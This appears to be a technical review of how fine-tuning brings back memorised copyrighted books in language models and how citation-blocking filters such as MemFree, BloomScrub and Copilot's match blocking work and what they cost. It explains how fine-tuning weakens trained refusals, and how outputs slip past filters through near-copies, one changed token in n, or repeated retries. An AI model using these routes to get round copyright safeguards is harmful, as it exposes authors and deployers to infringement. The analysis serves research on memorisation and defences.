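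The same fine-tuning made little difference to the original model. It more likely undid the restraint that instruction tuning had added than taught the models to predict old-fashioned prose, which should also have improved the original model and the scores on the other four books. The fine-tuned chatbot still recited less than the original model, which could mean that instruction tuning had erased some of the memorised text or that fine-tuning had only partly restored access to it.

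Ma and colleagues also tested the chatbot fine-tuned on 1,000 samples on a larger set of 32 books. The books' scores had a correlation of 0.5 with their number of ratings on the review site Goodreads. *The Communist Manifesto* scored 0.95, *Alice* 0.91 and *Romeo and Juliet* 0.76. Popular books probably have more copies online, so this result is consistent with the earlier evidence that repetition drives memorisation.

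Only the highest scores are strong evidence of recall, because the continuations were short and Jaccard similarity ignores word order. In a separate test, the models wrote book-length texts by continuing from their own output, and the instruction-tuned model scored highest on the two recently added books. Ma and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may make a model more likely to reproduce newer text. A simpler explanation is that any long, fluent English text shares many common words with a book.

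The researchers fine-tuned the model with LoRA and examined which weights changed. Only about 14% of the original weights changed by more than 1% of their value, and about 0.15% changed by more than 100%. The large changes were mostly in the lowest layers, where the share of weights affected was about seven times as high in the attention parts as in the feed-forward blocks. These results suggest that a small adjustment is enough to restore recitation. They don't establish that the lower layers control recitation, because the researchers did not reverse the changes layer by layer to see which mattered.

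### Plot summaries and 81 books

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested whether fine-tuning could bring back copyrighted books in OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. (This Liu is not the one who led the 2025 experiment on deleted sequences.) They fine-tuned the models to expand a plot summary into a passage in a named author's style, which is roughly what a commercial writing assistant does. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 books by 47 authors. Each book was left out of the fine-tuning data used for its test, and the prompts contained no long extracts from the books.

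For 30 of the books, the fine-tuning data was other books by the same author. For the remaining 51, which were by 32 authors, it was only Murakami's novels.

Liu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in at least one run of five or more words. They calculated it in four steps:

1. They divided the book into passages of 300 to 500 words and generated 100 outputs from the summary of each passage.
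2. A program found every run of at least five consecutive words that an output shared with any part of the book.
3. It removed any five-word stretch that also appeared in the prompt, then discarded what was left of a run if it had fewer than five words.
4. It marked the surviving words in the book, combined the marks from all the outputs, and divided the number of marked words by the length of the book.

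Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage averaged 7.4%, and its longest run was 26 words. After fine-tuning, coverage across the three models averaged 35% for books by the same author and 49% for books by authors other than Murakami. The longest runs exceeded 460 words. The table shows GPT-4o's results on five books after fine-tuning on Murakami.

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run before | Longest run after |
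|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 11 words | 394 words |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 18 words | 425 words |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 10.8% | 69.2% | 17 words | 444 words |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 8.2% | 57.0% | 15 words | 201 words |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 12 words | 17 words |

The two groups contain different books, so the higher average for unrelated authors does not mean that Murakami is better training material than an author's own work. The group of unrelated authors includes many bestsellers, and coverage rose strongly with a book's popularity. Liu and colleagues also got very similar results with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, so Murakami was not a special case.

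Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels and, separately, on machine-written stories, and tested both versions on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Woolf's novels were about as effective as Murakami's at bringing back memorised text, while the machine-written stories had much less effect. They conclude that real books work because they overlap with the pretraining data, and that training on familiar material restores a model's access to other text it has memorised.

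### How much of the coverage is memorised text?

Cooper and colleagues criticise this paper and others for using short matches or prompts that leak the target text. In a separate critique, Cooper argues that the paper's coverage figures do not validly measure memorisation, but accepts the longest runs as genuine extraction.

The row for *The Love Hypothesis* shows that short matches alone can produce high coverage. GPT-4o covered 43% of the novel without producing a run longer than 17 words. Cooper counts 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model with coverage between 20% and 51% but no run of more than 20 words from the passage that the prompt summarised. Coverage also combines matches from 100 generations per passage, so the text generated for each book is about 100 times the book's length.

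Cooper also objected that the paper did not show how much of the coverage came from short runs. The latest version reports that, for books by authors other than Murakami, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Average coverage was 49%, so the long runs made up roughly 3% of the text of an average book. This share varies widely, and for GPT-4o on *Coraline*, long runs made up 68.9% of the book.

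Prompt leakage is harder to rule out. The summaries were about half as long as the passages and described events in the original order. On average, they contained 57% of a passage's proper nouns and 20% of its content words. Step 3 removes exact five-word overlaps, but a model can still produce a match by combining words from different parts of the summary. In Cooper's invented example, the summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the book but shares no five-word run with the summary.

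Liu and colleagues offer two defences in the latest version of their paper. First, they compared the test books with unrelated books, and with outputs generated for unrelated books, and found far fewer matches. This is a fair check for stock phrases but not for leakage, because the prompts for those outputs described different stories. Second, they found almost no correlation between how much of a passage its summary gave away and the longest run the model produced. This helps to show that leakage doesn't explain the long runs, but it is weak evidence about the short runs, which make up most of the coverage.

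The long runs are better evidence of memorisation, because no summary contains enough of the original wording for a model to reconstruct 400 consecutive words from it. Many runs also came from passages that the prompt did not summarise, so the summary could not have leaked their wording unless the summarised passage shared it. These made up 39.9% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words. In *Midnight's Children*, 23 different prompts produced the same passage.

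The test with machine-written stories is less decisive than it first appeared. According to Cooper, coverage was far from zero, although an earlier version of the paper described the result as "near-zero extraction".

| Model, tested on *The Handmaid's Tale* | Coverage after machine-written stories | Coverage after Murakami | Longest run after machine-written stories | Longest run after Murakami |
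|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 72.3% | 18 words | 425 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 70.8% | 64 words | 326 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.3% | 50.6% | 90 words | 244 words |

GPT-4o's coverage tripled from 6.3%, but its longest run stayed at 18 words, so the extra matches may have come from learning the task, without any change in recall. Gemini and DeepSeek, however, produced runs well above the 37-word minimum, so machine-written stories did not stop them from reciting the novel.

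Murakami's novels differ from these stories in more than their overlap with pretraining data. As Cooper points out, training on literary prose might make a model better at turning a detailed summary into sentences like a novelist's. Fine-tuning on good fiction written after the models' training cutoff would help separate the two explanations. A more important test, also missing, is a matched comparison that repeats the whole procedure on novels published after the cutoff. Without it, nobody knows what coverage a fine-tuned model would reach on a book it had never seen.

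The three models mostly reproduced the same words from the same books, which Liu and colleagues attribute to shared training data. But all three received the same summaries, so leakage from them would also make the models' results agree.

The origin of the memorised text is uncertain too. Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the longest runs and found no exact match for about 90% of those over 150 words. They see this as evidence that the developers trained on complete books, perhaps from pirated collections that contain almost all of the test books. But when they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, only about 13% were still missing, so most of the long runs were available on the web in some form.

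The best evidence that instruction tuning suppresses text without erasing it comes from a smaller experiment in the same paper. Meta released the original and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so Liu and colleagues could test the same books at each stage. The original model reached 92.0% coverage and produced runs of up to 2,680 words. Coverage was 10.5% to 24.5% in the instruction-tuned model and rose to 49.7% to 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. This fine-tuning also brought back text from two French novels, although the data was all in English. These percentages have the same weaknesses as the other ones, but the pattern matches what Ma and colleagues found with a different kind of prompt and a smaller model.

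### Consequences for companies that sell fine-tuning

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can't rely on trained refusals, because fine-tuning can weaken them even when the customer doesn't intend it to. Checking customers' data for copyrighted books wouldn't solve this either, since fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels brought back text by Margaret Atwood. Someone who wants help imitating one novelist could unknowingly publish another's sentences.

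An output filter is separate from the model's weights, so fine-tuning doesn't remove it. Google's filter was still active in these tests. The fine-tuned Gemini often returned an empty response with a notice naming the book it had begun to recite, such as *Sapiens*, *The Hunger Games* or *The Da Vinci Code*. Liu and colleagues say that these blocks lowered some of Gemini's scores. They describe no such blocks for GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1, so the experiment doesn't show how well a filter would have worked on those models.

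Even with Google's filter, Gemini's outputs covered 85.1% of *Sapiens* and included a run of 445 words from it. Gemini had 100 attempts at each passage, so text could get through even if the filter blocked most attempts. A filter also has to check outputs against the pretraining data to catch this kind of regurgitation, because the customer's own documents would not contain *Sapiens*. A company that releases a model's weights can't make users run a filter.

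The legal risk depends partly on how easily someone can recover a book. Liu and colleagues argue that their results could weaken a fair-use defence, because two American courts that ruled for AI companies in 2025 had no evidence of models reproducing the plaintiffs' books. Cooper replies that the outputs are no substitute for buying a book, because they contain scattered fragments mixed with other text, and a user would need the original both to write the summaries and to put the fragments in order. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book, although the fine-tuning cost only around $300.

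This objection is strong for most of the 81 books but weaker for *Coraline*, where long runs covered more than two thirds of the text. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to ask whether a work is straightforward to extract. It is also unclear whether a work would meet that test if its text appears only after a customer has fine-tuned the model.

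## How does citation-blocking work?

Citation-blocking compares a model's output with a stored record of its training text, or of other text the developer wants to protect, and stops the model from repeating any passage longer than a set length.

The technique has several names. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, call their version MemFree decoding. In Google's *GenerateContentResponse*, a reference page for developers, the word for a match is "recitation", and engineers also speak of recitation checks and verbatim filters. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, count MemFree as one kind of "copyright takedown", a broader term that includes retraining a model to forget a text. (This Wei is not the one who led the *Hubble* experiments.)

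Citation-blocking is easy to confuse with a setting in many text-generation programs that stops a model from writing the same n-gram twice in one answer. Engineers use that setting to keep a model from writing the same sentence over and over. Both methods ban n-grams, but the repetition setting compares the output only with itself, so a model could still recite a page of a novel if no n-gram on the page repeated. Citation-blocking would stop the recitation, but it wouldn't stop the model from repeating a new sentence of its own.

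Google's *Troubleshooting guide* for its Gemini models lists recitation and repetition as separate problems. It advises developers to address recitation by making their prompts as unusual as possible and raising the temperature. Most of its advice on repetition concerns output formatting, such as tables with overlong rows of hyphens.

### Checking the whole answer or each token

The simplest filter checks the model's finished answer against the training data and rejects it if there is a match. The model then generates a new answer with different random choices. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring.

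Retrying works poorly when the model is very likely to produce forbidden text. If a share q of its answers to a prompt contain such text, it needs 1 / (1 − q) attempts on average to produce an acceptable one. That is about 1.5 attempts for the *Gatsby* quotation that Llama 1 completed about 35% of the time, and 100 for a passage that the model recites 99% of the time. Under greedy decoding the model gives the same answer every time, so if the first answer is blocked, every retry will be blocked too.

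A check on the whole answer can also be too lenient. A filter that rejects only answers found in full in the training data will allow one that copies most of a paragraph and then ends differently. Ippolito and colleagues note that models often start with memorised text and then diverge from it.

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by rewriting the answer. Its system, BloomScrub, waits until the model finishes, then finds every stretch of 25 or more characters that also appears in the protected text. If the longest stretch exceeds a limit, such as 50 characters, another model rewrites the answer using a list of the copied stretches. The system repeats the check and rewrite up to a fixed number of times. If an exact quotation over the limit remains, the system can refuse to answer, which guarantees that no such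 quotation reaches the user.

MemFree decoding checks each token before the model writes it, so it never has to reject a finished answer. This suits chatbots that display text as they produce it. However, the filter needs the model's probabilities at every step, so only someone who runs the model can use it. A filter for finished text works with any model, including one available only through a company's website.

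### The MemFree algorithm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before the model is put to use, a program collects the n-grams in the training text and stores them in a form that allows fast lookups.
2. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token.
3. The filter joins the last n − 1 tokens of the text to a candidate token and looks up the resulting n-gram.
4. If the n-gram is on the list, the filter sets that candidate's probability to zero.
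5. The usual decoding method picks from the tokens that remain. The text grows by one token, and the process returns to step 2.

Setting some probabilities to zero raises the others in proportion. If the banned tokens had a combined probability of B, each permitted token t gets

P′(t) = P(t) / (1 − B)

Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.90 and "a" a probability of 0.06, and the filter bans only "the". The probability of "a" then rises to 0.06 / 0.10, or 0.6, so a word that the model would rarely have produced becomes its most likely output.

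The filter rarely has to test the whole vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, it can start with the most probable token, work down the ranking and stop at the first one that passes. Under top-k sampling, it removes banned tokens before the k most probable are selected, so the model still samples from k tokens.

Step 3 needs only one lookup per candidate, however long the text is. A text of 500 tokens contains 491 overlapping 10-grams, and adding a token creates only one more, the 10-gram that ends in the new token. The filter already checked the other 491 while the model was writing the text.

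The filter doesn't check the user's prompt for listed n-grams. But in Ippolito and colleagues' code, the last n − 1 tokens, which the filter combines with each possible next token, can include part of the prompt. If a prompt ends with the first nine tokens of a listed 10-gram, the model can't output the tenth.

### A worked example

Suppose n is 5, each word is one token, and the training text is "the cat sat on the warm mat near the door". Its ten words form six overlapping five-word runs, from "the cat sat on the" to "warm mat near the door". The model has memorised the sentence and begins to reproduce it.

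The model can write "the cat sat on" unchecked, because the filter looks for runs of five words. From the fifth word onwards, the filter checks each proposed word.

| Run that the model's first choice would complete | In the training text? | Word written |
|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on **the** | Yes | a |
| cat sat on a **warm** | No | warm |
| sat on a warm **mat** | No | mat |
| on a warm mat **near** | No | near |
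| a warm mat near **the** | No | the |
| warm mat near the **door** | Yes | window |

The filter bans the second "the", so the model writes its next choice, "a", instead. Every five-word run that includes "a" is new, so the model can return to the original wording for the next four words. The first run without "a" is "warm mat near the door", so the filter bans "door" and the model writes "window".

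The result is "the cat sat on a warm mat near the window". It shares no five-word run with the training text, though eight of its ten words are unchanged. Near-copies like this are the method's main weakness.

A model that keeps returning to its memorised text has to change about one token in every n. Ippolito and colleagues saw this pattern when they prompted GPT-Neo with text from its training data and set n to 10. Many of the blocked tokens were the first after the prompt or around the tenth, and most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes.

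### Storing billions of n-grams

The filter has to do at least one lookup for every token the model generates, and a modern training set is too large to search that often. So Ippolito and colleagues use a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that never misses a member but sometimes reports a non-member as a member.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, a program runs it through k different hash functions, each of which turns it into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, the program computes its k positions and checks the bits there. If any of them is 0, the n-gram is not in the set. If they are all 1, it is probably in the set, but other n-grams may have set the same bits.

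Since no bit ever goes back to 0, the filter can't miss an n-gram that someone has added. Its mistakes are all false positives, which make the model avoid a harmless token. Their rate depends on the number of bits. For N distinct n-grams and a false-positive rate of p, the required number of bits is

m = −N × ln(p) / (ln 2)²

and the best number of hash functions is k = (m / N) × ln 2, rounded up. At a rate of 1%, this gives 9.6 bits per n-gram and seven hash functions. About half the bits in such a filter are 1, so the probability that an unlisted n-gram finds a 1 at all seven of its positions is about (1/2)⁷, or just under 1%.

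| False-positive rate | Bits per n-gram | Hash functions | Size for a million n-grams | Size for a billion n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 | 4 | 0.6 MB | 0.6 GB |
| 1% | 9.6 | 7 | 1.2 MB | 1.2 GB |
| 0.1% | 14.4 | 10 | 1.8 MB | 1.8 GB |
| 0.01% | 19.2 | 14 | 2.4 MB | 2.4 GB |

Each tenfold reduction in the false-positive rate requires only another 4.8 bits per n-gram. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the n-grams, so a run of 50 tokens takes up the same space as a run of 5. A fine-tuning corpus of a million tokens contains at most about a million n-grams, so its filter needs about 1.2 MB at a false-positive rate of 1%.

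Ippolito and colleagues report that a filter holding every 10-gram in the 800 GB Pile takes up 40.5 GB. They reduced this to 1.6 GB by leaving out 10-grams that were not repeated, reasoning that models mostly memorise repeated text. At this size, 10,000 lookups took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core, so a 50-token answer with one lookup per token would take about a quarter of a millisecond to check.

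In experiments, the filter held only 10-grams that occurred at least ten times in the training data. The largest GPT-Neo model reproduced more than 12,000 of 30,000 test passages word for word without the filter, and four with it. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so they were not in the filter. The cut-off saves a lot of space, but the filter is then guaranteed to block only the n-grams it lists.

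Another way to save space is to store strings taken at intervals instead of every overlapping string. *Data Portraits* (2023), a paper on publishing Bloom filters of training sets so that outsiders can check what the sets contain, does this with 50-character strings in its "strided" filter for the Pile. If the stored strings lie end to end, only a copied passage of at least 99 characters is certain to contain a complete one.

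*StarCoder* (2023), a report on an open model for writing code, describes a Bloom filter of 50-character strings that takes up 26 GB, about 3% of the size of the training data. Users can run the filter as a quick first check and then search a full index of the data, because the filter can detect a match but can't show which document it came from.

### Choosing n and the list

A small n makes the filter ban ordinary phrases, and a large n lets longer memorised passages through. *Data Portraits* gives a rough idea of how long a string must be before it is unlikely to be an ordinary phrase. In a large part of the Pile, 79% of 10-character strings also occurred elsewhere in the same text, compared with 7.5% of 25-character strings and 1.6% of 50-character strings (about eight words).

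Ippolito and colleagues chose a match length of 10 tokens by looking at examples, because there is no agreed measure of the best length. They describe this choice as very conservative. At that length, their filter, MemFree, can block "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" and even the single word "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious", which their model splits into at least ten tokens. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which proposes a different way to reduce copying, compares its method with MemFree at five match lengths from 3 to 10 tokens.

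The table compares the minimum matches of several filters, assuming about 0.75 words per token and 6.5 characters per word, including the space. Copilot is GitHub's programming assistant.

| Filter | Shortest run it looks for | Approximate length in English words |
|---|---|---|
| MemFree, as tested in *Anchored Decoding* | 3 to 10 tokens | 2 to 7 |
| BloomScrub | 25 characters | 4 |
| MemFree, as tested by Ippolito and colleagues | 10 tokens | 7 |
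| GitHub Copilot | About 150 characters | 23 |

All of these are shorter than the 50-token minimum that researchers use when they count a passage as extracted. A developer who only wanted to pass that test could set n to 50, but the model could then copy 49 tokens, change one and copy another 49. A model reciting continuously has to change about 10% of its tokens when n is 10, compared with 2% when n is 50.

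The developer must also decide which texts to list. Ippolito and colleagues suggest leaving out sources that are acceptable to repeat, such as Wikipedia and legal documents. Wei and colleagues instead consider listing only works whose owners have asked for protection. A short list requires fewer resources and interferes less with ordinary writing, but it doesn't protect works that nobody thought to add.

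### Capitals, spaces and punctuation

A filter that compares tokens does not match "The" with "the", because they are different tokens. An extra space or a changed comma also produces a different n-gram. A program can catch these variants by converting both texts to a standard form before comparing them. Zhang and colleagues do this for capitals, spacing and punctuation. *StarCoder*'s search index converts capitals to lower case and replaces accented letters with plain ones.

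Standardising text is simple for a finished answer but harder during generation, because the filter has to convert each candidate token into characters, standardise them, and compare the result with a list of character strings. One token can add several characters and complete several strings at once, so the filter may need several lookups where the token version needs one. It must also standardise the stored text and the output in the same way, or it will miss matches.

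Standardising text makes the filter stricter as well as harder to evade. Zhang and colleagues' version would treat a heading in capitals and the same words in a sentence as the same string. A developer protecting a novel usually wants this, but in computer code, changing the capitals can change what a program does.

### Exact indexes for small collections

Someone who fine-tunes a model on one author's work can index the corpus exactly instead of using a Bloom filter, because the corpus is small. The 3 million tokens of Dennett's writing take up 12 MB at four bytes each. A sorted list of every position in the corpus, which lets a program find any n-gram quickly, takes another 12 MB. A Bloom filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would take only 3.6 MB, but the difference hardly matters on a modern computer.

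An exact index has no false positives and lets the developer trace a match to its essay. The developer can also remove a document from the index later. An ordinary Bloom filter doesn't allow this, because resetting the document's bits to 0 could erase other n-grams that share them. Exceptions are also easy to add. For example, if n is 10, the filter would block the longest string that Dennett's imitator shared with him, which was mostly a book title, unless the developer made an exception for the title.

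The developer should list every n-gram in a fine-tuning corpus, even those that appear only once, because the model may train on each one for several epochs.

To also block pretraining text that fine-tuning brings back, a developer could combine the exact index with a Bloom filter of the pretraining data and ban any token that completes an n-gram in either. But companies rarely publish their pretraining data, so a customer usually can't build that filter.

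### GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company added an option in June 2022 to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spacing.

In 2026, GitHub still lets individual users choose between "Allow" and "Block" for suggestions that match public code, while members of some organisations inherit their employer's choice. With "Block" on, most Copilot products compare each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with public code on GitHub. If they find a match or a near match, they don't show the suggestion. The check runs on finished text and does not steer the model to a different token. GitHub has not published the exact method or defined a near match.

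Because the comparison includes surrounding code, a short suggestion can count as a match if it completes a passage the programmer has started typing. The same is true of MemFree when the n-gram it checks includes the last tokens of the prompt.

Copilot's filter searches an index of all public repositories on GitHub. GitHub refreshes this index every few months. The index differs from the model's training data, so the filter can block code that the model was not trained on, and it can miss memorised code from other websites or from repositories deleted before GitHub built the index. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

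When "Allow" is on, Copilot shows the matching code and can give the addresses of the files that contain it, along with any licence it finds. For suggestions that appear as the programmer types, it records these references only if the programmer accepts the suggestion unaltered. The programmer can then credit the source or remove the code.

According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the "Block" setting does not apply to the agent that writes code on its own in the background. The agent leaves in place matching code that "Block" would otherwise hide, and highlights it in a log with a link to the original.

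### Google's recitation check

Google's check for Gemini can cite a source or stop the answer. Google says that its Cloud products cite a web page when they quote from it at length, and that citations for code may include the licence. Users of Gemini Code Assist, Google's programming assistant, can choose not to receive code that matches a cited source.

For developers building on Gemini, a citation marks where the matching text starts and ends in the answer, and can include the source's address, title, licence and publication date. If the check stops the answer instead, the developer receives the code RECITATION, which means the content may be recited from a source. On its reference page, Google does not give the minimum length of a match, name the collection it searches, or explain when the system cites a source and when it stops the answer.

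The citations suggest that Google's system keeps some record of where text came from, which a Bloom filter alone could not provide. Liu and colleagues also received notices naming *Sapiens* and other books from their fine-tuned Gemini, which is consistent with this.

The check can stop an answer partway through. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer named Daniel describes this happening to answers from Gemini 3 Flash. In one case, the model had produced 347 tokens in response to a prompt of about 256,000 tokens. The final message contained no text, only the RECITATION code and a notice that the content might resemble existing copyrighted works. Daniel's product summarises legal documents that its users upload, so the check had probably blocked a legitimate answer.

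## What does citation-blocking cost in fluency and usefulness?

When Google's recitation check cut off Daniel's legal summaries, his users could see that something was wrong. A token-by-token filter such as MemFree does less obvious damage because the answer continues, but with a word the model would not otherwise have produced. The harm depends on how much more probable the banned word was than the alternatives, and on whether any of them would do.

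### The cost of one ban

If the filter bans a token to which the model gave probability q, each permitted token t becomes 1 / (1 − q) times as likely as before. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new distribution. The ratio is the same for every permitted token, so the result is simple:

shift = Σ P′(t) × log₂[P′(t) / P(t)] = −log₂(1 − q)

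| Probability of the banned token | Increase in every other token's probability | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | 0.01 bits |
| 50% | 2 times | 1 bit |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.3 bits |
| 99% | 100 times | 6.6 bits |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 10 bits |

By this measure, excluding the token this way changes the distribution as little as possible. But the change is still large when the model gives the token a probability close to 1.

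Models assign nearly all probability to a single next token when they recite training text, so the filter changes their output most where memorisation is strongest, as a developer would want. Ippolito and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared GPT-Neo's output with and without the MemFree filter on 5,000 prompts. The filter hardly changed output that already differed from the training text.

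A model can also be almost certain of a token because grammar, spelling or arithmetic requires it. The formula assigns the same penalty to banning an adjective in a memorised novel as to banning the last digit of a sum, even though the adjective has many good substitutes and the digit has none.

### Damaged names, dates and sums

MemFree bans only the last token of a listed n-gram. Zhang and colleagues point out that this leaves the previous n − 1 tokens in place, so the model has to finish a phrase it has already begun. If those tokens are "in spite", almost no word except "of" is grammatical. If they are the first half of a surname, any substitute produces the wrong name. In code, one wrong bracket or variable name can stop the program from running.

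Wei and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat to continue a report about a tropical storm. With a filter that lists news articles turned on, "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" became "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season", and storms of "Category 3 or above" became "Category 2". The model also misspelt "hurricanes" and ran words together. A reader could spot the misspellings but would have no way to tell that the category was wrong.

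The filter also damaged an answer unrelated to the news. When asked to add $8,000 and $4,000, the model wrote "$12,00", most likely because Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, which makes "12,000" six tokens long, counting the comma. Wei and colleagues used n = 6, so a single article on the blocklist containing "12,000" would ban the final zero.

On MT-Bench, a standard chatbot test graded by another model, the unfiltered version of this answer scored 10 out of 10 and the damaged version scored 9. Average scores on such tests may therefore understate the harm to a user who needs the number.

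A smaller n causes these problems more often because more names, figures and stock phrases are long enough to match. Even with n = 10, Ippolito and colleagues' filter flagged "As of the census of 2000, there were" and "children walk with their dog on a leash", which are too ordinary to count as plagiarism.

### False positives

A Bloom filter also bans some n-grams that were never in the training data. If each check has a false-positive rate of f and the checks are independent, the chance that an output of T tokens contains at least one mistaken ban is

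1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

| False-positive rate | Outputs of 50 tokens affected | Outputs of 500 tokens affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% |

At the 1% false-positive rate that Ippolito and colleagues used, the filter would wrongly block about five tokens in a 500-token answer. Most of these errors would do little harm, because the model usually has a reasonable second choice. Reducing the rate to 0.01% would only double the size of the filter, so a developer has little reason to accept 1% in a product.

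The checks are not fully independent, because a Bloom filter always returns the same result for the same n-gram. A phrase it wrongly flags is therefore banned every time. If that phrase is a product's name or a common line of code, the same error will recur in many answers, and regenerating an answer will not help.

### Did the MemFree authors find any loss?

Ippolito and colleagues report that MemFree had "no observable impact" on the model's usefulness. To support this, they count how many reference answers for standard writing and question-answering tasks contain a 10-gram that the filter would ban. This analysis does not compare a model's scores with and without the filter.

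| Type of reference answer | Answers with at least one banned 10-gram | Share of all 10-grams banned |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers (arXiv) | 86.8% | 1.4% |
| Summaries of U.S. bills | 88.6% | 3.0% |
| One-sentence news summaries | 18.5% | 1.6% |
| Answers to questions about a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| German news summaries | 58.7% | 2.6% |
| Russian descriptions of data | 99.6% | 42.9% |

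This rate shows how often citation-blocking would stop a model that would otherwise write the reference answer exactly. It is a worst case because real models seldom write the reference answer, and changing one word of a long summary barely affects its score.

Most of the 10-grams blocked in scientific summaries are probably false positives. About 1% of 10-grams should match the filter by accident, leaving only 0.4% that match the training data. False positives alone would affect 87% of summaries containing 200 10-grams, which is almost exactly the observed share. A larger filter would prevent most of this blocking.

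Setting n to ten tokens would do little for the Russian text. GPT-Neo's vocabulary was built for English and breaks Russian words into many tokens, so ten tokens may cover only a word or two. A developer who filters several languages would need a larger n for some of them, or a minimum length in characters.

Few SQuAD answers contain a banned 10-gram because nine in ten are too short to contain any 10-gram. Among the longer ones, proper names are a common problem. Ippolito and colleagues acknowledge that n = 10 may be too strict for factual tasks and leave a fuller study of the effect on usefulness to future work.

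### Tests with the filter on and off

Wei and colleagues made such a comparison with CoTaEval, a benchmark for methods that stop a model from reproducing listed documents. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on CNN articles for three epochs and put 1,000 of the articles on a blocklist. They then tested how closely the model's continuations resembled the listed articles, how well the model answered questions about facts in listed and unlisted articles, and how fast it ran.

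They compared MemFree with four kinds of alternative:

- A system prompt is a standing instruction, in this case not to reproduce copyrighted text.
- Random noise changes the model's ranking of likely tokens.
- R-CAD retrieves the matching listed article and makes the tokens that it favours less likely.
- Unlearning trains the model further to make it forget the listed articles.

The copying score is the probability that a method's output is less similar to the original than another randomly chosen method's output. Higher values are better in every column.

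| Method | Copying score | Facts, listed articles | Facts, other articles | General knowledge (MMLU) | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 1.00 |
| MemFree, n = 6 | 24.8% | 36.2 | 37.9 | 35.3 | 0.94 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 28.9% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 14.7 | 0.99 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 0.53 |
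| Unlearning (four versions) | 30.3–66.2% | 16.9–28.3 | 15.9–25.8 | 15.8–33.1 | 1.00 |

MemFree lowered the model's score by about 11% on facts from articles on its blocklist and 7% on facts from other articles. The second loss may be partly chance, since the margins of error overlap. But a real loss is plausible, because news stories share names and phrases, and a six-token run from a blocklisted story can easily appear in the answer to a question about another.

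The unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence about fluency, because MMLU is a multiple-choice test whose answers are too short for an n-gram filter to affect.

R-CAD appears to reduce only speed, but this is because it turns off when it finds no closely matching article. When Wei and colleagues made sure it found the right article, the score on listed articles fell to 5.7. Unlearning has no effect on speed once finished, but they estimate that finding good settings took about 30 hours of GPU time per version.

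The choice of n largely explains why Wei and colleagues found a loss of fluency or usefulness and Ippolito and colleagues did not. In a second set of tests, Wei and colleagues put the listed article in the prompt of the original Llama 2 7B Chat and varied n.

| Filter | Copying score | Facts, listed articles | Facts, other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 53.9 | 55.8 |
| n = 6 | 63.0% | 47.3 | 53.9 |
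| n = 12 | 48.4% | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| n = 24 | 43.0% | 53.9 | 55.8 |

At n = 12 the loss almost disappeared, but the filter also prevented less copying. Ippolito and colleagues used n = 10, which is closer to 12 than to 6. Because the questions in this benchmark have short factual answers, the recovered score at n = 12 does not show that long passages read well.

### Newer measurements

Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found a modest loss when they tested MemFree on news. It reduced the question-answering score from 47.9% to 45.0% on one dataset and from 27.7% to 25.8% on another. A model that graded the filtered text for relevance, faithfulness and invented content scored it 0.1 to 0.2 points lower out of 5. Their own system, BloomScrub, which rewrites the finished answer instead, left the question-answering scores almost unchanged.

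The least favourable result comes from *Anchored Decoding*, whose tests used Llama 3.1 70B and passages from 16 copyrighted novels. A second model graded the fluency of the continuations out of 5, and a fact-checking program measured the share of correct claims in biographies that Llama wrote. To meet the paper's demanding target for protection, a method has to close at least three quarters of the gap in copying between Llama and a model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text.

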